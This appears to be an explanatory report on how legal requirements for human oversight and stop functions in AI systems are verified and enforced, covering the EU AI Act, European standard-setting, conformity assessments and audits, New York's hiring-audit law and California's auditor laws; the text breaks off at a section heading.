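# Verifying and enforcing human oversight and shutdown requirements for AI

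## What the law requires and what has to be proved

An oversight mandate is a legal duty to ensure that people can monitor an AI system, override it and intervene in its operation. A stop capability is the technical and organisational ability to halt an AI system, or part of it, when needed. The two overlap but are distinct, since an automatic cut-out can halt a machine that nobody is watching. The best-known mandate is in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Verifying compliance is harder than writing the rule, because a regulator, a customer or a court has to find out whether the overseer and stop button described in the paperwork would be effective in practice.

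The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, remote biometric identification, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. The provider is whoever develops such a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. If a software firm sells a hospital a CV-sorting tool for hiring nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Another company may sell a product built on a frontier developer's model.

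National market surveillance authorities check products on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. The Commission's AI Office has that role, with some exceptions, when the same company or group built both the AI system and the general-purpose model inside it. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, outside customers who deploy such a system remain under national supervision.

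### What a provider must build

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph matters most for a compliance check, because it sets out what the overseer must be able to do. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, those abilities are:

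- (a) to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
- (d) to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
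- (e) to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Only point (e) covers intervening in the running system, though it is easily confused with point (d). A recruiter who ignores a ranking has overridden one output, as point (d) describes, but the software keeps ranking everyone else. The whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a CV sorter and a surgical robot need not have the same controls, and a provider can argue that its product needs less than the full set.

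The phrase "safe state" causes more trouble. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system reaches one. The Act also leaves open who may order a halt and on what evidence. Switching off a credit scorer is probably safe enough, but switching off software that allocates electricity may itself cause an accident. A tester needs to know beforehand what result would count as a pass, and at present the provider has to specify it.

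The overseer's role can also make oversight hard to prove. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. With a gate, the system cannot produce a decision until the person contributes, for instance by approving it. With a switch, the system runs by default and the person can veto or redirect it. A stop button makes its user a switch. Unless the user presses it, the output is the same whether they were watching closely or had left the room. Baum and Laux do not regard watchful inaction as idle, since a vigilant overseer would have caught a defective output, but the output contains no evidence of whether the overseer would have done so.

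### What a deployer must do

Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires a deployer to use the system in line with its instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The deployer must monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to consider that use in line with the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must cooperate with any action those authorities take.

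Beyond that, a deployer is free to organise its own resources, which leaves a lot of room for weak evidence. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked about Article 26(2) point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can identify the overseer, but it doesn't show whether that person has the training to recognise a malfunction or the authority to shut down a system on which a whole department relies. Baum and Laux argue more generally that occupying the right place in the causal chain is not enough without capacity, information and authority.

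The Act gives both the stop button and the duty to suspend to private parties. Perez notes that no public authority may press the button. Authorities can order an operator to withdraw or recall a system, but they depend on the operator to carry out the order. The Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have.

### When the duties begin, and which systems escape them

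None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules had an original deadline of August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" of 8 July 2026, postponed them. In its recitals the European Union gives the reason: the technical standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, has the new dates:

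- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit and education;
- 2 August 2028 for AI inside the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices.

According to the guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amending regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. For most purposes, the AI Act does not apply directly to Section B products. Their own sectoral laws are eventually to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Industrial machines, where a red emergency button is most familiar, will therefore get their AI oversight rules from machinery law.

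Under *Article 111*, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. The recital behind the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies it on grounds of legal certainty and continuity of use, and equates a significant change with a "substantial modification".

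Critics object that the delay could leave some high-risk systems outside the Act. Soares (2026) interviewed Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act, for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* while the delay was still a proposal. Caroli said that a hiring system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely unless somebody substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to rush products out early, especially the riskier ones with the most obligations. The size of the gap will depend on which changes authorities consider "significant". Providers revise AI products often, and a redesign in 2028 could bring an old hiring tool under the rules, though routine fixes presumably would not. An inspector therefore has to establish when a system reached the market and how it has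 changed before checking whether its stop button meets the requirements.

### How few laws contain a stop

The EU is unusual in having such a rule. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' safety frameworks, for provisions that let an authority order a halt, require a private party to carry one out, or require a built-in ability to halt. Seven contain a binding requirement of at least one of these kinds: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

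Of the seven laws, only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the Korean acts, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, target the AI system in operation. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can demand that they do so. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The other four laws act on a service or its use. California's, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The provider must do this within ninety-six hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

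The proportion should be read with some caution because it depends on what Perez counts. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state statutes on companion chatbots, each counted separately; without them the figure would be seven of twenty-seven. He also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and at least one of those, in Texas, lets a state department suspend an automated vehicle's authorisation. Counting the chatbot laws differently would not change his findings that only three instruments reach a running system and that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make no provision for halting a model already in operation. Microsoft's more general Responsible AI Standard goes a little further, since it lists discontinuing a system as one option when evidence shows that the system is not fit for its purpose.

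### Four claims behind "it has a stop button"

A provider that tells a regulator its system has a stop function may be making any of four claims. The first is that the mechanism exists, meaning that there is a button, command or procedure and someone has the authority to use it. The second is that the mechanism halts the system when tried. The third is that people notice the problem and decide to use the mechanism before the damage is done. The fourth and most demanding is that the whole arrangement would work in a real emergency, when conditions are worse than in any test and several things may go wrong at once.

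Perez illustrates the difference between these claims with an escalator accident. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was within reach of the people around him. Surveillance video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

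An inspection the day before could have confirmed that the button was there and properly marked, and the employee showed that the escalator could be stopped. But nobody stopped it in time, even though conditions were about as easy as they could be, with the danger in plain view and no permission needed. Indifference explains only part of this, because two riders tried to help by pulling briefly at McCluskey before moving on, but did not reach for the button.

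In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second rider, and this time it stopped within about two minutes. Between the two incidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. The incidents show how much the outcome can vary on the same escalator, but two are too few to prove that the campaign caused the faster stop.

Training and a clear rule are not enough to make people intervene either. Perez cites aviation research which found that pilots abandon the landing in only about 3% of cases when their approach to the runway becomes unstable, even though they are required to.

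An emergency shutdown can fail even when the equipment works and the operators are alert. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers that were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. People who run routine tests assume that nobody has tampered with the stop. With AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision, halting the model also does not cancel instructions it has already issued, and other programs may still carry them out.

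### Which evidence bears on which claim

Most available evidence concerns the less demanding claims. The table shows the most that each kind of evidence can establish, though a given certificate or inspection may establish much less.

| Evidence | What it consists of | Claims it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Technical documents on how to meet a legal requirement | Existence; working when tried, if the standard calls for a test |
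| Certificates and audits | An outside body's review of a product or organisation | Existence; working when tried, if the assessor operates the stop |
| Logs and documentation | Records of what the system and its overseers did, and when | Existence; timely use in past events |
| Experiments on overseers | Trials in which people check outputs containing known errors | Timely use, under the conditions of the experiment |
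| Proof tests and drills | Periodic tests of the equipment; rehearsals that include people and procedures | Working when tried; timely use in the rehearsed scenario |
| Frontier developers' demonstrations | A developer halting its own model in front of others | Working when tried, for the copies it controls |
| Official inspections | An authority's examination of papers, premises or the live system | Existence; working when tried, if inspectors ask for a trial |
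| Incident records | Accounts of what happened when something went wrong | All four, for that one event |
| Enforcement cases | Orders, fines and judgments | Whichever claim the case turned on, usually after harm |

Incident records are the only kind of evidence here that regularly covers real emergencies. Drills, experiments and demonstrations take place under test conditions, and inferences from those conditions to an emergency can be wrong. Incident records are also biased, because when an overseer stops a system early enough to prevent harm, probably nobody files a report. This bias affects even a collection as large as the roughly 1,400 cases of AI harm that Perez analysed.

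## What the European standards ask a provider to show

To test the stop function that Article 14 requires, an inspector would need to know how quickly the system must halt and what should happen to work already under way. EU product law normally leaves such details to a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request that explains how a company can meet a legal requirement. The EU has done this since 1985, when it began limiting its product laws to "essential requirements". The standards for AI are late, and the one on human oversight was still in development in July 2026.

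### How a standard gets legal force

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the AI standards. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of European countries. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which experts join through their national body. The European Commission set out the normal route in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

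1. The Commission sends a standardisation request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It sent the first AI request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.
2. Working groups in JTC 21 write the draft. Seven Commission officials have observer status and advise on the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. The finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone interested can comment through a national member.
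4. The members hold a formal vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step gives the standard its legal effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a system that follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. In its public guidance on the AI standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts a system has to disprove conformity.

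For a stop button, the presumption would matter most in borderline cases. If an inspector presses the button and the system keeps running, the authority has proof of non-compliance. But suppose a cited standard allowed the system sixty seconds to stop and it took fifty. An authority that considered fifty seconds dangerous would have to show that the Act requires more than the standard does. The European Parliament or a member state can also formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

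Before citing a standard, the Commission checks it against a list agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Tests must be reproducible and allow compliance to be verified objectively, and the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. The amended request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act but not Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. Even a complete set of standards would therefore not establish whether the hospital or bank using a system has given its overseer enough training and authority.

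### Where each document stands

The table uses the July 2026 status list in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, and adds later news about citation. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Document | Subject | Status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 | Yes, with Article 17 |
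| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026 sent out for enquiry | None |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development in July 2026 | None |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 | None |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 | None |

EN 18286 was the first standard the Commission cited for the AI Act. It did so in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a December update from the law firm Arthur Cox. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026.

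The presumption it confers is of limited use for proving oversight, because Article 17 covers how the provider runs its business, including its written procedures for testing and validating systems. A provider could have an excellent procedure for testing stop buttons and still sell a product whose button fails, because the procedure had a gap or staff didn't follow it. An authority that accepts the presumption for Article 17 cannot conclude from it that the product meets Article 14.

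The risk management draft, prEN 18228, deals more directly with the product, but a provider cannot fully apply the standard until the documents it relies on are final. It incorporates requirements from a document it calls "prEN 18229-1", which covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. Two months later, the Luxembourg data sheet listed those subjects as three separate parts, so the cross-reference will have to change.

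An international committee is also working on ISO/IEC 42105, which is meant to give guidance on human oversight of AI systems. CEN can adopt international standards as European ones, but the Commission does not accept them automatically. The Commission has already ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a way of meeting Article 17, partly because that standard is based on a different understanding of risk.

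### A documented process without a pass mark

The enquiry draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives a fair idea of the proof involved. A provider identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and evaluates whether the risk is acceptable. It then adds controls, verifies them and evaluates the remaining risk. It keeps the test plan and other records in a risk management file. According to its scope clause, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

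For example, a provider of software that ranks emergency patients by urgency might rely on a stop function to limit the harm from a run of wrong rankings. It might decide that the software must stop ranking within ten seconds and give staff a plain list in order of arrival, while a competitor might allow five minutes. Both would need objective criteria and would have to take account of the state of the art, but the draft gives no figure for deciding which of them is right. An assessor could object if a provider had set no criterion or had never tested the product against it, but would find it much harder to object that the criterion was too lax.

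There is a reasonable case for leaving the level open, since no single stopping time would suit every kind of high-risk system. Makers of medical devices have long set their own risk criteria under ISO 14971, from which the draft takes its definition of a risk management file. But the Commission's checklist requires reproducible tests and rules out arbitrary choices. About a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts against that checklist in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

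The draft defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a product fulfils specified requirements. The evidence may come from a test, an inspection, alternative calculations or a review of documents. On that definition alone, a provider could verify a stop function by reading its design specification. Whether the provider must activate the function depends on the draft's clauses on testing and risk control, and on what the oversight standard adds.

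The draft also provides for testing in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulation, which can include a usability study. A provider could choose to use such a test to gather evidence about whether people notice a fault and reach for the control in time.

prEN 18229-3 could settle some of this without a universal stopping time. It could, for example, require every provider to trigger the stop while the system is under normal load, measure how long it takes and record the state in which the system ends up. Providers would still choose their own limits, but buyers and authorities could compare the results. A standard that only required the provider to document a stop procedure would mostly prove that the procedure exists.

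### The shortcut of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays at a joint meeting of their technical boards on 14–16 October 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures, which aimed to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the formal vote could be skipped, and any comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version of the standard.

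CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They stressed that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication.

Skipping the second vote may matter less than delaying the response to comments. The national members will already have backed the draft at the enquiry stage, so a second vote would often confirm the first. But a consumer group might point out during the enquiry that a draft lets providers verify a stop function from documents alone. Under the shortcut, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with that weakness, and if the Commission cited it, providers would have the presumption of conformity while JTC 21 worked on the correction. The main safeguard is the Commission's review, because the Commission can refuse to cite a defective standard.

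### Who writes the standards

The shortcut also gives more influence to the people who draft the standards. In January 2025, nine months earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* argued that technology companies dominated the drafting. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, interviewed more than ten people active in AI standard-setting and studied public documents and social media. It named Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Google and Oracle among the companies deeply involved, and described independent experts and civil society as outnumbered and underfunded. It also warned that the resulting standards would be weak enough to undermine the Act. This was a prediction, because JTC 21 had not yet finished any of the harmonised standards.

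Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

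The Commission replied in February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the results, but said the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not yet apply, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude the companies that build AI systems and understand them best.

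The European Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This counters the claim that industry outnumbers everyone else, but outsiders can do little to check the figures. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission holds no official statistics of its own. The "independents" are especially hard to assess because a consultant with undisclosed industry clients might count as one. A headcount also doesn't show who did most of the writing.

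Participation also varies by organisation. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, but the environmental coalition ECOS seems mainly to follow the work from a distance. EU grants pay for much of this participation. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, though that has to cover its work on standards of every kind. The Commission's own evaluation found that long procedures and the cost of taking part still hold such groups back.

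CEN and CENELEC answered separately, in a statement that the Commission attached to its reply. Their rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies, though they noted that outsiders can comment during the public enquiry. They said they had gone further than usual for AI, with a dedicated website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. Neither replaces minutes, so if the oversight standard accepts a document review where a live test was possible, outsiders will see the result but not who argued for it or why.

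In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards bodies. On 27 November she formally asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

By then the Commission had proposed a wider reform of standard-setting. It would give the standards bodies new transparency duties and make standards developed under EU law free to access, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The Parliament and the Council still have to adopt it, so it may come too late to affect how JTC 21 writes the first oversight standard.

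### What a provider can rely on in the meantime

Until the Commission cites an oversight standard, a provider has to show compliance with Article 14 directly with its own evidence. Following a draft gives no presumption of conformity, even if the final version is very similar. EN 18286 can support the provider's account of how it organises testing, but the provider still has to produce test results for its own stop function.

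Article 41 allows the Commission to fill the gap itself by adopting "common specifications" in place of missing or inadequate standards, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance instead, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

A provider can still use the method in prEN 18228. Before testing, it would write down what counts as a safe halt for its product and how long the halt may take. It would then test the stop function under realistic conditions and keep the results, including any failures. An authority might reject the criteria, but it would have a specific claim to check.

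The delay gives the standards bodies more time, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers fixed the new dates without linking them to the publication of standards, and advises companies not to count on another extension. EN 18286 was published in July 2026 and cited in October. If citation takes about as long for the oversight standard, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish it by about the end of August 2027 for it to carry a presumption of conformity when the first high-risk duties apply on 2 December. Providers would then have only a few months to test their products against the final text.

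## Certificates, conformity assessments and independent audits

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, to check the provider's evidence that the system meets the requirements. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment alone. For others, a notified body does it, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

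### The AI Act's two routes

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own compliance. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, and that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the technical documentation. It also examines that documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. If satisfied, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and enters the system in an EU database.

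Annex VI does not require anyone to run the system again at this stage. The documentation must contain signed and dated test reports, so a provider that has tested its stop function should have the result on file. Outsiders will normally see that result only if an authority asks for it.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the same documentation and assesses the quality management system. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. A certificate lasts up to four years for the uses in Annex III and up to five for products in Annex I. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and can test the AI system again.

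The route depends on the kind of system:

| System | Route | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | Annex VI only | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has fully applied cited standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems in Annex III | Annex VII | A notified body; for police, migration and asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority |
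| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the AI requirements | Depends on that law; often a notified body |

The delay in the standards could leave providers of biometric systems unable to choose the self-check. They can choose it only if they have applied cited standards, or common specifications, for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 doesn't meet this condition because it covers Article 17. If no cited standards or common specifications for Articles 8 to 15 are available by December 2027, all these providers will need an outside assessment.

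They may have trouble getting one. Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, warned in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. It considered the remaining time tight even for medical devices, whose deadline is August 2028.

The 2026 amendments mainly concern products and do not change the self-check for hiring tools. The new text of Article 43(3), in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds the provider's quality management system to the assessment of a regulated product. It also lets notified bodies already designated under product law assess the AI inside those products. The recitals on EUR-Lex limit that power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it will expire about six months before the product duties begin. To continue after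 that, the bodies will need a designation under the AI Act, for which the amendments provide a single application.

The recitals also make clear that a product does not have to go to a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so. When a system supervised by the AI Office needs third-party assessment, the Commission is to be responsible for that assessment. Smaller companies can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission still has to write the form, and how much detail the form requires about testing will affect how much an assessor can learn about a stop function.

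### One hiring tool, two procedures

Consider again the software firm that sells a hospital a tool for ranking nursing applicants. Suppose the tool also sends rejection letters to the applicants at the bottom of the list. It has a "pause" command that should stop the ranking and hold back any unsent letters.

The firm has to use internal control. Its quality manager finds a report in the file showing that the ranking stopped four seconds after an engineer issued the command on a test server. The firm had set itself a limit of ten seconds, so the tool passes. The report is good evidence that the mechanism exists and some evidence that it works when tried. But if the test server had no connection to the mail system, the report wouldn't show whether letters already in the queue still go out, and nobody outside the firm would have had a chance to notice this gap.

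Hiring tools can't take the Annex VII route, but if they could, a notified body might notice that the firm's test left out the letters, ask why, and demand another test. If the second test was no better, the notified body would have to run an adequate one itself. This would provide better evidence that the pause command works when someone uses it.

Neither procedure would establish whether the hospital's recruiters notice a problem and pause the tool in time. The assessment takes place before the sale, when the hospital may not have chosen its overseers. After an update, the tool might start rejecting every applicant with a foreign nursing diploma, and a recruiter who sees only the top twenty names could miss it for weeks. The results of a usability study with other recruiters might not apply to a busy hospital. Performance in a real emergency would also remain untested, such as when the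 mail system fails while the only trained recruiter is on leave.

Assessors may only review documents, even for human oversight requirements that they could test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into specific checks and sorts them into "controls", which examine processes and safeguards, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. It lists seven checks for human oversight, including confirming that an operator can take control at any time, and classifies all seven as controls. Stress testing and deliberate fault injection appear only under technical robustness.

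Buscemi and colleagues do not present the list as exhaustive. An assessor could confirm a manual override by using it, but one who treats the override purely as a control could accept the manual's description of it instead.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A provider may also show customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The certifier reviews documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. Certificates normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

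If the hiring-tool firm had thirty products, the auditor might follow only a few of them from design to release, and the ranking tool might not be among them. If it was, the auditor could ask for the latest test report on the pause command and check that someone had signed it, but would not have to issue the command itself.

The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 mainly cover how a firm organises oversight. In the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, the standard supports one of the seven oversight checks, which is that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements. The standard's guidance also covers human reviewers with authority to override the system, and plans for failures, which can include turning features off or rolling back to an earlier version. An auditor can check that the firm has a rollback plan and someone in charge of it, but the standard sets no time limit for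 completing a rollback.

A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including the competence of their auditors and the time they must allow for an audit. It should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable, but the audits still assess the management system.

The Commission has ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting Article 17, so a certificate under that standard gives no presumption of conformity and cannot replace either conformity assessment route under the Act. A hospital comparing two suppliers could reasonably prefer the certified one, since a firm with orderly procedures is probably more likely to have tested its product, but the hospital should still ask for the test report.

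### What happened when New York required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to make companies carry out and publish algorithmic bias audits of commercial products. The audits compare outcomes by race and gender, so they provide no evidence about stop functions, but they show how an audit mandate can perform.

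Employers published few audits in the early months. *Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article about the research, gives 14 audit reports and 12 notices for a group of 267 employers. By either count, about one employer in twenty had published an audit.

Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. The collection contained 44 reports covering 116 audits, and the reports came from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

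These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing audit may mean that an employer uses no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. In most of them, the tools passed the rule of thumb that federal regulators use for bias, although Consumer Reports mentions forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools fail it. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results, since a published audit that reveals discrimination could help someone sue. A company's lawyers might advise that breaking the audit law was less risky than publishing such an audit.

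In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

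The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A regulator is most needed in those cases. The department has promised to adopt most of the thirteen recommendations.

The AI Act's database should help European authorities avoid part of this problem. A provider that claims an exemption for a system in one of the Annex III categories must still register it and document its reasoning, which gives authorities an entry to question. But if a provider decides that its product falls outside those categories, it leaves no entry, much like a New York employer that posts nothing.

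### California's auditors for frontier developers

Most outside scrutiny of frontier developers comes from a few small groups, mainly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They assess models under contracts with the companies that build them. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California adopted two laws on the subject the same month.

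Senate Bill 813 creates a designation for independent verification organisations, meaning AI auditors that have shown the state's Government Operations Agency that they can assess the risks of AI systems or models. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. The law does not oblige any developer to hire a designated auditor (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), but it gives developers one legal incentive to do so. If someone later sues over harm from a developer's system, an audit that followed an identified standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

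Applicants for the designation propose their own benchmarks and methods, and SB 813 does not require them to test a stop function. Whether an auditor tries to halt a model will depend on the auditor's chosen method and its agreement with the developer. A designated organisation must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but the bill does not require the report to include findings about particular models, so the public may not learn the result of any such test.

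The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state registry may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that lawmakers weakened this rule. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for twelve months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous twelve months. The final law instead bans audits by anyone with an interest or relationship likely to impair their independence.

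Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies in September to speed up both laws and asked a group of experts for further proposals. Their recommendations, which he presented on 18 November 2026, would replace the voluntary system with compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, Random Lengths News reports. The state would set baseline standards and license auditors. The auditors would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, and they cover only catastrophic risks, so they would not improve audits of hiring tools.

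### Auditors who depend on their clients

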